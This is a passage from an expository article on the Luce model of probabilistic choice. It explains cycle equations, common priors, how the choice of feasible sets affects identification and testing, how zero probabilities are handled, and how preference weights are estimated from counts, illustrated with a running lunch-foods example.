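For the lunch data this is 7 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 1, so the only thing to check is whether the odds of apples to dates match the odds obtained by chaining through cheese. Adding {bread, dates} raises the number to 9 − 4 − 4 + 1 = 2.

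The formula compares the number of free probabilities in the data with the number of free weights in the model. A set with k members has k − 1 free probabilities, because the last one follows from the others. The three lunch sets therefore have 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. A Luce model for four connected alternatives has three free weights, because one of the four only sets the scale. Since three weights determine all four probabilities, the probabilities must satisfy one equation. Each component has its own arbitrary scale, so for the same set sizes and number of alternatives, a model with more components has fewer free weights and the data must satisfy more equations.

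The proof uses a graph in which two alternatives have a separate link for each feasible set that contains both, so a pair can have several links. A set of k members needs only k − 1 of its links, chosen to leave exactly one route between any two members, because the others add no information. In the first lunch set, one could keep apples–bread and bread–cheese and drop apples–cheese. Taking logarithms turns each cycle equation into a linear one, in which the log-odds around the cycle add up to 0. The equation for a combination of cycles is then the sum of the equations for its parts, so the observer needs only enough cycles to build all the others. By a classical result, that number is links minus points plus components. The trimmed lunch graph is a square with four links, four points and one component, so the answer is again 4 − 4 + 1 = 1.

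Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues give a simple algorithm for finding a suitable collection of cycles in the trimmed graph. The algorithm finds any cycle, records it, and deletes one of its links, then repeats these steps on the remaining graph until no cycles are left. None of the recorded cycles is redundant, because each contains a link that is missing from all the later ones. The list also has exactly the length that the formula requires, so its equations imply those for all the other cycles.

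Their worked example has five alternatives in three sets. With drinks in place of its letters, a café offers {tea, coffee, water} on Mondays, {tea, coffee, milk} on Tuesdays and {tea, coffee, juice} on Wednesdays. The count is 9 − 3 − 5 + 1 = 2. The trimmed graph has a link between tea and coffee for each day, and a link from tea to that day's third drink. The Monday and Tuesday links between tea and coffee form a two-step cycle, so we record it and delete the Monday link. The Tuesday and Wednesday links form another, so we record that and delete the Tuesday link, which leaves no cycles. The two equations require the odds of tea to coffee to be the same on Monday as on Tuesday, and on Tuesday as on Wednesday, so comparing Monday with Wednesday would be redundant.

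The remaining links form a tree, with exactly one chain between any two drinks, and are just enough to compute the weights in step 4 of the procedure. These links determine the prior, and each deleted link provides one check on it. The observer can choose which links to delete.

### Pairs, complete data and defaults

For some common designs, the cycles that matter are short. If the data cover every pair and no larger sets, the product rule is enough, as Luce and Suppes showed in 1965. It gives one equation for each of the n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles among n alternatives, but only (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 of these equations are independent. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues show that one can pick any alternative x and check only the triangles that contain it. Those equations make the odds of a to b equal to the odds of a to x times the odds of x to b. When this product replaces each side of a triangle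 a, b, c that avoids x, the odds involving x cancel, so that triangle's equation also holds. This leaves 10 triangles to check instead of 20 for six alternatives, and 36 instead of 120 for ten.

If the data cover every feasible set, constant odds is enough, so the observer only has to check cycles of two steps. For any longer cycle, let E be the union of its feasible sets. Because the data include choices from E, constant odds lets the observer replace the odds at each step with the odds of the same two alternatives in E. The whole cycle then lies inside one set, where its equation holds automatically. There can still be many equations to check. With ten alternatives, the data contain 4,097 free probabilities that must fit nine free weights, which takes 4,088 independent equations.

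Constant odds are also enough when every feasible set contains the same default, such as leaving the shop without buying anything. The default gets a weight of 1, and every other alternative gets a weight equal to its odds against the default. If those odds are the same wherever the alternative appears, the weights fit every set, and longer cycles cannot make the odds inconsistent. Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues find this reassuring for applied work, because economists' models of discrete choice typically include such an outside option and the standard tests of those models are in effect tests of constant odds.

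They also treat data with two defaults, where every set contains at least one of them. Cycles of up to four steps then suffice, or up to three if some set contains both defaults. The lunch data fit the three-step case, because every set includes apples or cheese and the first includes both. Their single equation follows the cycle from apples to cheese to dates and back to apples.

### Chaining choices without odds

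Economists have long used chains of choices to infer rankings. In revealed preference theory, someone who chooses x when y is available reveals that x is at least as good as y. *Choice and Market Design* (Alva and Doğan, 2021) defines the transitive closure of this relation, which ranks x at least as high as y if a finite sequence of such comparisons leads from x to y. The comparisons in the lunch data chain together in the same way, but they also have numbers attached.

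The ordinal theory also rules out cycles, through the *congruence* axiom that Richter introduced in 1966. Suppose an observer knows which alternatives a person finds acceptable in each feasible set. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the axiom as ruling out any sequence in which each alternative before the last is acceptable in some set containing the next, and the last is acceptable in a set where the first is available but not acceptable. Richter proved that the axiom holds exactly when there is a ranking under which the acceptable alternatives in every observed set are the best ones. Like the General Product Rule, this result covers any collection of feasible sets.

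The two theories also simplify in similar ways. Suppose someone always takes apples over bread, bread over cheese, and cheese over apples. No two of these choices contradict each other, so they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out only contradictions between two choices. They violate congruence because the three together form a cycle. Alva and Doğan show that the weak axiom guarantees a ranking if the union of any two observed sets is also an observed set. The person in the example would then have to choose from all three foods, and any choice would break the weak axiom. A larger set that contains the whole cycle plays the same role here as E did in the argument about constant odds.

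The ordinal closure can deliver only an order. The same limit applies even to Afriat's 1967 theorem, the starting point of the survey by Dziewulski and colleagues. The theorem shows that a consumer's purchases at varying prices fit a well-behaved utility function exactly when they contain no revealed preference cycle with a strict link. But the function's values carry no more information than the ranking, since any other function that orders the bundles the same way explains the purchases equally well.

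If an observer of the lunch data recorded only which food the person took more often in each set, the resulting order would be apples, bread, cheese, dates. That order would be the same if the person had chosen apples over dates 60 times in 100 instead of 80, even though the odds of apples to dates would then be 1.5 along one chain and 4 along the other. The order doesn't reveal this conflict because both chains still rank apples above dates. Requiring the chains to agree on the odds makes the magnitudes recoverable, and it means more patterns of choice could refute the model.

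Zero probabilities connect the two theories. *A stricter canon* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2025) applies the product form of the cycle equation to all cycles, including those in which the person never takes some of the alternatives. For example, a person might always take apples over bread, but be equally likely to take either food from {bread, cheese} and from {apples, cheese}. These choices satisfy the General Product Rule, since apples and bread have no link and the graph contains no cycle. In the stricter version, the product from apples to bread to cheese and back is 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 in one direction and 0 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0 in the other, so the equation fails. Congruence also fails, because bread is as good as cheese and cheese is as good as apples, yet the person rejects bread for apples.

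Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues prove that the stricter condition holds exactly when a fixed ranking determines which alternatives the person ever takes from each set, and fixed weights determine how often they take each of those. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues had derived the same two-stage description from Luce's choice axiom, but their proof needs choices from every finite set. The choice axiom is too weak for arbitrary collections of sets, because it imposes no restriction when no observed set contains another. Under positivity, the ranking excludes no alternatives, and only the equations between odds remain.

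### The same problem with beliefs

Harsanyi's common prior problem is to determine whether the beliefs of several people with different information could have come from one shared starting belief. In Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues' version, X is a finite set of possible states of the world, and each person's information divides X into non-overlapping events. The person learns which event contains the true state and then holds a *posterior*, a probability for each state in that event. A common prior is a single distribution over X that yields every posterior by conditioning, just as a preference prior yields the choice probabilities.

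Using the lunch numbers, suppose that one of four suspects, a, b, c or d, committed a burglary, and that three detectives follow different leads. The first will find out only whether it was d. The second will find out whether it was a, b, or one of the other two. The third will find out whether it was b, c, or one of the other two. If the first detective rules out d, she will assign a, b and c probabilities of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. If the second is left with c and d, he will assign them 2/3 and 1/3, and if the third is left with a and d, she will assign them 4/5 and 1/5. Chaining the odds shows that all three could have started from the same prior of 0.4 for a, 0.3 for b, 0.2 for c and 0.1 for d.

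If the third detective assigns only 3/5 to a when left with a and d, the odds from a to c to d and back to a multiply to 2 × 2 × 2/3 = 8/3 instead of 1, so no common prior exists. The detectives' different leads can't explain their disagreement, so they must have started with different beliefs or updated on their evidence in some way other than conditioning. The inconsistency requires at least two detectives, because the events that one detective might learn do not overlap, and some prior therefore always fits that detective's posteriors. A chooser's feasible sets do overlap, so even one person's choices may not fit any prior.

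Rodrigues-Neto proved in 2009 that positive posteriors have a common prior exactly when they satisfy the cycle equations. To apply this result to choices, we can treat each feasible set as one event and every alternative outside it as a separate one-member event. This divides X into non-overlapping events, as the belief problem requires. The extra events are harmless because someone with only one option chooses it with probability 1. For beliefs, the cycle equations also ensure that two people who learn the same event hold the same posterior. Choices don't need this condition because a chooser has only one set of probabilities for each feasible set.

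Researchers on common priors worked out the cycle methods first. The working-paper version of *A stricter canon* (Rodrigues-Neto, Ryan and Taylor, 2024) points out that assuming the data cover every possible event would be unnatural in the common-prior problem. Most theorists of choice, by contrast, had assumed that their data cover every possible feasible set. The formula for the number of independent equations comes from a 2012 article on common priors. In 2013, Hellwig showed that cycles of four steps are enough if every event that one person might learn overlaps every event that any other person might learn. Data with a common default satisfy the corresponding condition on feasible sets, and for them two steps are enough.

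## Which feasible sets have to be observed

Chaining needs feasible sets that overlap, and researchers usually have to pick the sets before they see any choices. To isolate the effect of which sets they pick, suppose they learn the choice probabilities in every observed set exactly. Anything still unknown is then due to the sets that weren't offered, and repeating the same offers won't reveal it. Also assume positivity until zero probabilities come up below.

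### Components and free weights

Imagine that the shop in the lunch example only ever offers {apples, bread} and {cheese, dates}. The odds are the same as before, 4/3 for apples to bread and 2 for cheese to dates. The comparison graph now has two components, and many preference priors fit the choices. Here are two of them:

| | Apples | Bread | Cheese | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
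| Second prior | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.31 |

Under both priors, the person chooses apples 4/7 of the time from {apples, bread} and cheese 2/3 of the time from {cheese, dates}. But from {apples, cheese}, the person would choose apples 67% of the time under the first prior and 6% under the second.

The priors differ only in how they divide the total weight between the components. If apples and bread together have weight s, the prior is 4s/7 for apples, 3s/7 for bread, 2(1 − s)/3 for cheese and (1 − s)/3 for dates. Every s between 0 and 1 fits equally well.

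Multiplying all the weights in one component by the same positive number leaves the observed choice probabilities unchanged, because each observed set lies inside a single component and the factor cancels. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that rescaling components in this way is the only change to the weights that leaves these probabilities unchanged. With m components there are m such factors, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 fixes one of them, leaving m − 1 free.

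The researcher can still partly predict choices from sets that mix the two components. If the shop offered {apples, bread, cheese}, the odds of apples to bread would be 4/3 whatever share went to cheese, so apples would get less than 4/7 of the choices. The share for apples has no useful lower limit, because cheese could get nearly all the choices.

One more set joins the components if it contains a member of each. If the shop offered {apples, cheese} and the odds were 2, s would have to be 0.7, which gives the first prior in the table. A set with k members can reduce the number of components by at most k − 1, by merging k of them into one. Connecting ten alternatives therefore takes at least nine pairs, three sets of four, or one set of ten.

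### Identifying, refuting and predicting

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm distinguish three goals that a researcher might have for an experiment: identifying the prior, being able to refute the Luce model, and predicting choices from sets that the experiment leaves out. The first goal requires chains between all the alternatives, and the second requires a cycle that passes through more than one set.

A design can allow identification, refutation, both, or neither. The table shows all four cases, one of which includes eggs as a fifth food. The last column uses the formula for the number of independent cycle equations.

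| Observed sets | Components | Is the prior unique? | Equations to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| {apples, bread}, {cheese, dates} | 2 | No | 0 |
| {apples, dates}, {bread, dates}, {cheese, dates} | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| {apples, bread}, {cheese, dates}, {cheese, dates, eggs} | 2 | No | 1 |
| {apples, bread, cheese}, {cheese, dates}, {apples, dates} | 1 | Yes | 1 |

If the overlaps between feasible sets form no cycles, the Luce model can fit any choice probabilities. We can give one alternative a weight of 1 and work outwards through the sets. Each new set shares only one alternative with the earlier sets, so its choice probabilities determine the weights of its other members. No alternative is weighted twice, so the weights cannot conflict, and a perfect fit to such data is no evidence for the model.

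A design that contains a cycle may still leave some of its sets untested. Suppose a researcher has data from {apples, cheese} and {bread, cheese}, and then adds {cheese, dates}, {cheese, eggs} and {dates, eggs}. The new pairs form a triangle, so the data could now contradict the model. But the triangle's equation involves only the new pairs, so whether it holds doesn't depend on how the person divided their choices in the first two sets.

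The result is different if the researcher starts with {apples, bread} and {apples, cheese} and adds {bread, dates} and {cheese, dates}. Neither collection contains a cycle, but together they form a square, whose equation restricts all four pairs. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that choices from new sets can contradict the existing data, and not just each other, exactly when some elementary cycle uses both old and new sets. Under positivity this depends only on which sets the researcher offers, so the researcher can check it before collecting any data.

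Researchers can predict choices from a new set only if all its members already belong to one component. Data from {apples, bread} and {cheese, dates} therefore don't predict choices from {apples, cheese}, but they do once the researcher adds data from {bread, dates}. Prediction can be possible even when the data don't identify the prior. For example, predicting how a person would choose among cheese, dates and eggs doesn't require knowing how those foods compare with apples.

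When chains already connect all the members of a set, the model predicts the choices from that set. Offering the members together closes a cycle, so the observed choices can refute the model. By the formula of Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues, a new set with k members adds k − 1 free probabilities, each of which either merges two components or adds an independent equation. If the shop adds {bread, dates, eggs} to the original three lunch sets, there are two new free probabilities. One tests the model's prediction that the odds of bread to dates are 3, and the other determines the weight of eggs.

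### Star designs and their repair

In a *star design*, the researcher picks one reference item and pairs it with each of the others. With n items this takes n − 1 pairs, the smallest number that connects all the items. The odds of choosing an item over the reference equal that item's weight relative to the reference. Because the design has no cycles, no pattern of choices can refute the model.

Suppose dates are the reference, and the odds of choosing each alternative over dates are 4 for apples, 3 for bread and 2 for cheese. The prior is then 0.4 for apples, 0.3 for bread, 0.2 for cheese and 0.1 for dates, as in the lunch example, and it predicts odds of 4/3 for apples over bread. If the person takes bread over apples nine times in ten, those odds are 1/9, so the prediction is wrong by a factor of 12, and the choices observed in the star would not reveal the error.

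Star designs are common in experimental economics and psychology. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm cite, for example, a 2018 experiment by Clithero that collected choice frequencies only for a star. Participants also made choices that did not involve the reference item, but only once each, and refuting the model was not the aim. A 2015 experiment by Davis-Stober and colleagues started from a star of comparisons between lotteries but added others that created cycles, although for different reasons.

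A star is easy to repair because it already connects all its items, so adding any set that contains at least two of them closes a cycle. Adding {apples, bread} to the star around dates gives one equation. Adding {apples, bread, dates} instead gives two, because the odds of apples to dates and of bread to dates must each be the same in this set as in the corresponding pair.

With seven items, six pairs are enough to connect everything, and each extra pair adds one equation:

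| Design for seven items | Pairs | Equations to check |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 6 | 0 |
| Single ring through all the items | 7 | 1 |
| Star plus three separate outer pairs | 9 | 3 |
| Star plus a full outer ring | 12 | 6 |
| Every pair | 21 | 15 |

Alós-Ferrer and Mihm recommend the design with three separate outer pairs as an example of an *efficient* one. Its three triangles meet at the reference item. The design identifies the prior and places every pair in a cycle, and removing any pair would destroy one of these properties. If one triangle's equation fails, the researcher knows which three pairs are involved. But the design never directly compares outer items from different triangles. A full outer ring makes some of these comparisons and links the triangles, so that any part of the data could contradict the rest, but it requires three more pairs.

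A design can be efficient in this sense and still use more sets than necessary. The single ring is also efficient, with seven pairs and only one equation. If people can choose sensibly from all seven items at once, the full set and any one pair from it are enough. Choices from the full set identify the prior, and choices from the pair test it, though only for those two items.

The three sets in the original lunch table also form an efficient design, and one of Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's examples has the same structure. Removing either {cheese, dates} or {apples, dates} would leave no cycle, and removing the three-member set would leave no observed choice involving bread. Adding {bread, dates} makes the design inefficient by their definition, because a smaller design already identifies the prior and has every set in a cycle.

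But their criterion counts sets, and a test can use a set without checking the weights of all its members. The single equation in the lunch example takes only the odds of apples to cheese from the three-member set. If the person had chosen apples 6 times, bread 81 times and cheese 3 times from that set, those odds would still be 2 and the equation would still hold, but the weight of bread relative to dates would rise from 3 to 54. Detecting an error in this weight would require choices from another set containing bread, such as {bread, dates}, so a researcher who cares about bread should keep that set even though it is redundant under the criterion.

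All these designs rely on positivity, and the researcher can't know in advance which alternatives people will never choose.

### When a person never chooses an alternative

A zero count in a small sample may be due to chance, but a true zero probability means that the person would never choose the alternative from that set, however many times they were offered it. For example, someone might never take day-old bread when fresh bread is available at the same price, yet take it half the time when the only other option is crackers.

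No preference prior fits this person. The day-old loaf would need a weight of zero in {fresh bread, day-old bread}, but that would rule it out beside crackers too. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) relaxes the ordinary model for this reason. Under the relaxed model, the choices imply that fresh bread dominates the day-old loaf, which the person may still choose when nothing available dominates it.

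The *general Luce model* has two parts. For each feasible set M there is a group C(M) of alternatives that the person sometimes chooses, and every alternative has a positive weight v. Then

P(a, M) = v(a) / Σ v(b), where the sum runs over every b in C(M),

if a belongs to C(M), and P(a, M) = 0 otherwise. The cycle theorem applies to this model, with links only between alternatives that the person sometimes chooses from the same set.

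Zeros can therefore change what a design achieves. The third design in the first table of designs, with {apples, bread}, {cheese, dates} and {cheese, dates, eggs}, has only one test, which compares the odds of cheese to dates in the last two sets. If the person never takes cheese when eggs are available, the three-member set has no such odds and the test disappears, although the components stay the same. Zeros can do more damage to a star, whose comparison graph has no links if the person always or never chooses the reference item.

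The model places no restriction on C(M), so a separate theory has to explain why some alternatives drop out. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm mention threshold rules, in which an alternative drops out when its relative utility is too low. Suppose the person with lunch weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 ignores any food if another on offer has more than three times its weight. Dates then drop out whenever apples are available, but not when the only other foods are bread and cheese. Among the three lunch sets, this changes only the choice from {apples, dates}, where the person now always takes apples.

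The observer can still recover the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 by chaining, because dates are linked to cheese, and cheese is linked to apples and bread. But these weights are not a preference prior, since conditioning on {apples, dates} would give dates a probability of 1/5 instead of zero.

Luce allowed for this kind of case in his 1959 book with an extra clause in the choice axiom. If the person never chooses x over y when only those two are available, removing x from a larger set that contains both leaves the other choice probabilities unchanged. A further axiom requires a chain of pairs linking x to y, where the person sometimes chooses each member of each pair. In the example, cheese links apples to dates in this way.

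Some critics thought the treatment "distinctly artificial". In *Extended Luce Rules*, Horan defends it by proving that Luce's axioms, which also include a form of transitivity, characterize exactly one class of general Luce models. In these models, the weights determine how choices divide, and an alternative can drop out only because of another with a higher weight. Horan suggests that someone who chooses this way may be saving effort by ignoring alternatives that are unlikely to turn out best.

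### A ranking with random tie-breaking

The choice axiom in its plain form, P(a, A) = P(a, B) P(B, A), applies even when some choice probabilities are zero, and the threshold rule violates it. From {apples, cheese, dates}, the person takes apples 2/3 of the time, cheese 1/3 of the time, and dates never. From the subset B = {cheese, dates}, the person takes dates 1/3 of the time. The axiom therefore requires the probability of dates in the larger set to be 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 rather than 0. Under the axiom, if dates are acceptable beside cheese, and cheese is acceptable beside apples, dates must be acceptable beside apples too.

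This is why the axiom, without positivity, is equivalent to the ranking with random tie-breaking that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived from it. The ranking sorts the alternatives into tiers, and the person chooses randomly within the highest available tier, with odds set by fixed weights. The softmax model behaves the same way as its noise vanishes. The person then chooses an alternative with the highest available utility, and the biases determine the odds among any that tie.

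Their proof constructs the weights one tier at a time. One alternative in each tier serves as the reference, and the weight of every other member equals its odds against that reference. There are no finite odds between members of different tiers, so the scale of each tier is arbitrary. The tiers are the components of the comparison graph, and they remain separate even if the researcher observes every feasible set.

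Testing the choice axiom may not reveal violations of this pattern when no observed set contains another, as in the lunch data. If the person always takes apples from {apples, dates}, the ordinary cycle equation doesn't reveal the violation either, because apples and dates are no longer linked and no cycle passes through more than one set.

The stricter cycle condition of Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues, which they call *strong cyclical independence*, does detect it, because it also covers cycles with zeros. From apples to cheese to dates and back, the products of the choice probabilities are

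4/9 × 2/3 × 0 = 0 in one direction and 2/9 × 1/3 × 1 = 2/27 in the other,

so no ranking with tie-breaking fits these choices, even though the general Luce model does.

The proof that the condition characterizes tiers with fixed weights is short. Suppose first that the choices have this form. There are three kinds of cycle to consider:

- If the person sometimes chooses both alternatives at every step, all the alternatives are in one tier. The products are equal because the weights cancel.
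- If the person never chooses either alternative at some step, both products contain a zero.
- In any remaining cycle, some step moves between tiers. A closed path that goes down a tier must also come back up. The lower alternative has probability zero at both steps. One of these zeros falls in each product, so both products are zero.

For the converse, suppose the condition holds. It includes the ordinary cycle equations, so the general Luce model fits. If no ranking explained which alternatives the person sometimes chooses, Richter's congruence axiom would fail. Then, in some cycle, the person would sometimes choose each alternative when the next is available, but at the last step would never choose the alternative that closes the cycle. The product would be positive in one direction and zero in the other, contradicting the condition.

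Rodrigues-Neto and colleagues also prove that strong cyclical independence implies the choice axiom wherever one observed set contains another. The two conditions are equivalent when the data cover every feasible set.

### An ordered series of priors

Suppose that someone takes cheese or dates only when there are no apples or bread. The odds of choosing apples over bread are 4 to 3, and the odds of choosing cheese over dates are 2 to 1. When all four foods are available, the choice probabilities are 4/7 for apples, 3/7 for bread, and 0 for cheese and dates. This is the only possible preference prior, and conditioning it on any set that includes apples or bread gives the correct choice probabilities. But conditioning it on {cheese, dates} means dividing zero by zero.

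The choice axiom holds in this case but does not determine the probability of choosing cheese from {cheese, dates}. It requires that probability, multiplied by 0, to equal the probability of choosing cheese from the full set, which is also 0, so any value from 0 to 1 satisfies it. The odds of cheese to dates are a separate fact about the person, and specifying them requires a second distribution.

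Game theorists met the same problem with beliefs. In equilibrium, a player may be certain not to make a particular move, yet the reason for avoiding it depends on how the other players would respond. The theory therefore needs probabilities conditional on events of probability zero. Hammond (1992), in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*, compares several ways to provide them. One uses an ordered series of distributions p₀, p₁, p₂, …, concentrated on disjoint sets of states. Conditioning on an event then means applying the usual rule to the first distribution in the series that gives the event positive probability.

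For the lunch foods, p₀ gives 4/7 to apples and 3/7 to bread, and p₁ gives 2/3 to cheese and 1/3 to dates. In {bread, dates}, p₀ applies, so the person takes bread every time. In {cheese, dates}, p₀ gives both foods probability zero, so the choice probabilities come from p₁.

Hammond proves that, on a finite set, each complete system of conditional probabilities corresponds to exactly one such series. The product rule that defines these systems has the same form as the choice axiom. So if X is finite and the data cover every feasible set, choices that satisfy the axiom determine a unique ordered series of priors. Under positivity, the series has only one member, the ordinary preference prior.

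Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces the use of a sequence of measures back to Rényi in 1956. He describes the sequence as a list of hypotheses. Someone who observes an event that the first hypothesis ruled out discards that hypothesis and turns to the second. With infinitely many states, the correspondence between these sequences and conditional probabilities needs further assumptions, including countable additivity.

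Log-odds can cover this case if they are allowed to be infinite. The log-odds of apples to cheese are then +∞, and those of cheese to apples are −∞. Hammond requires the log-odds around any triangle to sum to zero, and counts a sum that contains both +∞ and −∞ as zero. A triangle fails this requirement if it has infinite log-odds and they all have the same sign. The threshold rule produces such a triangle, since the log-odds from apples to cheese to dates and back to apples are 0.69, 0.69 and −∞.

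An ordered series is also the limit of ordinary priors. For a small positive ε, dividing p₀ + εp₁ by 1 + ε gives an ordinary prior whose weights sum to 1. With ε = 0.001, the odds of cheese to dates are still exactly 2, and the person would take cheese over apples about once in 860 choices. As ε shrinks, that probability approaches zero and the odds within each tier stay the same. Replacing ε with ε² gives the same limit, so the choices cannot determine a scale between the tiers.

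That missing scale doesn't matter for someone with strict tiers. If the researcher has observed only {apples, bread} and {cheese, dates}, the person might have a single prior with any s, or two tiers in either order. Adding {apples, cheese} distinguishes these cases. If the person sometimes takes each food, the odds determine s. If the person would always take apples, and the ranking model holds, apples and bread form the higher tier. The researcher can then predict choices from every set drawn from the four foods.

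## Estimating the prior from a finite number of choices

The lunch counts are invented, which is why they fit a single preference prior exactly. The counts from a real person with the same prior would differ by chance from what it predicts. Someone whose true odds of choosing apples over dates are 2.7 to 1 takes apples about 73 times in 100 on average, but any count from 64 to 82 would be unsurprising.

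Suppose the person took apples 70 times and dates 30 times from {apples, dates}, and that the other two sets gave the same counts as before. The direct odds of apples to dates are 2.33, while the chain through cheese gives 2 × 2 = 4. If these were exact probabilities, they would rule out the Luce model. With counts, the estimates from different chains differ even when the person has a prior, so we will assume that constant odds hold and that chance explains the whole gap. To combine the two estimates, we then need to know how reliable each one is.

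### The variance of a log-odds

Take the occasions on which the person chose either a or b from one feasible set, and let n_a and n_b be the two counts. Under constant odds, each of these choices is like the toss of a coin that lands on a with a fixed probability q, whatever else the set contains. If θ is the log-odds of a to b, then q = e^θ/(1 + e^θ), and the log of the probability of the observed choices is

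n_a θ − (n_a + n_b) log(1 + e^θ).

This function peaks where q equals the observed share n_a/(n_a + n_b), which makes n_a/n_b the best estimate of the odds. A sharper peak means a more precise estimate. The curvature at the peak is (n_a + n_b) q(1 − q), and in large samples the variance of the estimate is approximately the reciprocal of that. Putting in the observed share for q gives

variance of log(n_a/n_b) ≈ 1/n_a + 1/n_b.

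For the direct comparison of apples with dates, the variance of the estimated log odds is 1/70 + 1/30 = 0.048, so the standard error is 0.22. A range of two standard errors on either side of log 2.33 corresponds to odds between about 1.5 and 3.6.

The variance depends mostly on the smaller count. If the person takes one food 990 times and another 10 times, the variance is 0.101, about the same as for 20 choices of each. So when one item is rarely chosen, a thousand choices can estimate the log-odds no more precisely than forty evenly divided ones.

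Estimates from separate feasible sets have independent errors, so the variances of their log-odds add along a chain. The estimated log-odds of apples to cheese have variance 1/40 + 1/20 = 0.075, and those of cheese to dates 1/60 + 1/30 = 0.05. The log-odds of apples to dates therefore have variance 0.125 and a standard error of 0.35. The estimated odds are 4, but the true odds could easily be anywhere from 2 to 8.

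The variances do not add if two links come from the same set. In {apples, bread, cheese}, chaining apples to bread to cheese gives 40/30 × 30/20. The count for bread cancels, so the variance is 1/40 + 1/20 = 0.075. Adding the variances of the two links would give 0.142, nearly twice the correct figure.

### Why one chain is not enough

The best average of two independent estimates weights each by the reciprocal of its variance. The direct log-odds get a weight of 21 and the chained log-odds a weight of 8, so the average is

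(21 × 0.847 + 8 × 1.386) / 29 = 0.996,

which means odds of about 2.7. The variance of the average is 1/29, or 0.034, and the range for the odds narrows to between 1.9 and 3.9.

An analyst who used only the chain through cheese would throw away all 100 choices from {apples, dates}. To make up for that, the analyst would need 3.6 times as many choices from each of the chain's two sets. Longer chains give less precise estimates. If each link rests on 100 evenly divided choices, a single link gives the odds to within a factor of about 1.5, but a chain of ten such links gives them only to within a factor of about 3.5. Another problem is that an analyst who can pick the chain can pick whether the answer is 2.33 or 4.

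Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat each compared pair as a wire in an electrical circuit. If the wire's resistance is the variance of the pair's estimated log-odds, then the variance for any two alternatives, using all the comparisons, is approximately the resistance of the whole network between them. Resistances in series add, as variances do along a chain of comparisons. Adding a second route in parallel always lowers the total resistance, even if the new route's own resistance is high. Here, resistances of 0.125 and 0.048 in parallel combine to 0.034.

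Averaging chains by hand soon becomes impractical. One chain links bread to dates through cheese and another through apples, but both start from the same 30 choices of bread, so their errors are not independent and the simple weighting no longer applies. If a researcher has offered every pair from ten alternatives, 109,601 different chains connect any two of them, and nearly all share links. It is easier to find the nine free weights that best fit all the data at once.

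### Least squares on log-odds

Let u(a) be the logarithm of the weight v(a). Constant odds require u(a) − u(b) to equal the log-odds of a to b, so one method is to choose the u's that come closest to the observed log-odds. For data from separate pairs, weighted least squares minimizes

Σ [u(a) − u(b) − observed log-odds]² / variance,

where the sum runs over all the pairs. The solution takes one system of linear equations.

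The log-odds around the loop from apples to cheese to dates and back to apples should sum to zero, but they sum to 0.539. Least squares spreads this error across the three estimates in proportion to their variances, so the least reliable estimate changes most. Surveyors use the same method when a circuit of height measurements fails to close. The odds of apples to cheese fall from 2 to 1.58 and those of cheese to dates from 2 to 1.71, while those of apples to dates rise from 2.33 to 2.71. The adjusted odds are consistent, since 1.58 × 1.71 ≈ 2.71.

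When a set has more than two members, its log-odds share counts, so it is better to fit the logarithm of each count, with an extra constant for each set and each squared error weighted by its count. For the lunch data, this leaves the three odds above unchanged and gives bread a weight of 2.20 relative to dates. The preference prior is then 0.36 for apples, 0.29 for bread, 0.22 for cheese and 0.13 for dates.

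One way to use every chain is to compute weights from each spanning tree (a set of links that connects all the alternatives without forming a cycle) and take their geometric mean. *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean* (2017) proves that this gives the unweighted least-squares solution. The loop of apples, cheese and dates has three spanning trees, each formed by dropping one link. The trees give odds of apples to dates of 4, 2.33 and 2.33, whose geometric mean is 2.79. Weighting each tree by the product of the reciprocal variances of its links lowers the mean to 2.71.

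*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) uses the unweighted version, and notes that a computer can solve the equations in time nearly linear in the size of the data. But the method is less reliable when counts are small, because the variances used in the weighted version are themselves estimates and a single zero count makes a log-odds infinite.

### Maximum likelihood

The likelihood of a set of weights is the probability that a chooser with those weights would have made exactly the observed choices. Let N(a) be the number of times the person took a from any set, n(M) the number of times M was the feasible set, and V(M) the total weight in M. Each choice of a from M contributes a factor v(a)/V(M), so for independent choices from sets of any size the log-likelihood is

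Σ N(a) log v(a) − Σ n(M) log V(M),

with the first sum over alternatives and the second over feasible sets. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights that makes this as large as possible.

Only the total count for each alternative and the number of times each set was offered appear here, so the estimate does not depend on which sets the 110 apples came from. The totals that gave a misleading ranking at the start are all the analyst needs from the choices to estimate the Luce model, provided the analyst also knows how often each set was offered.

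Setting the derivative with respect to v(a) to zero gives

N(a) = Σ n(M) v(a)/V(M), where the sum runs over every M that contains a.

The right-hand side is the expected number of times the person takes a under the model. The best weights therefore make the expected and actual totals equal for every alternative. For the lunch data, they are 2.73 for apples, 2.22 for bread, 1.71 for cheese and 1 for dates. With these weights, the expected number of choices of apples is 36.8 from the three-member set and 73.2 from {apples, dates}. The person actually chose apples 40 and 70 times, and both pairs sum to 110. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a prior that matches the least-squares one to two decimal places.

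No formula delivers these weights directly, because every V(M) contains several of them. Zermelo's solution for pairs was to rearrange the condition as

new v(a) = N(a) / Σ [n(M)/V(M)],

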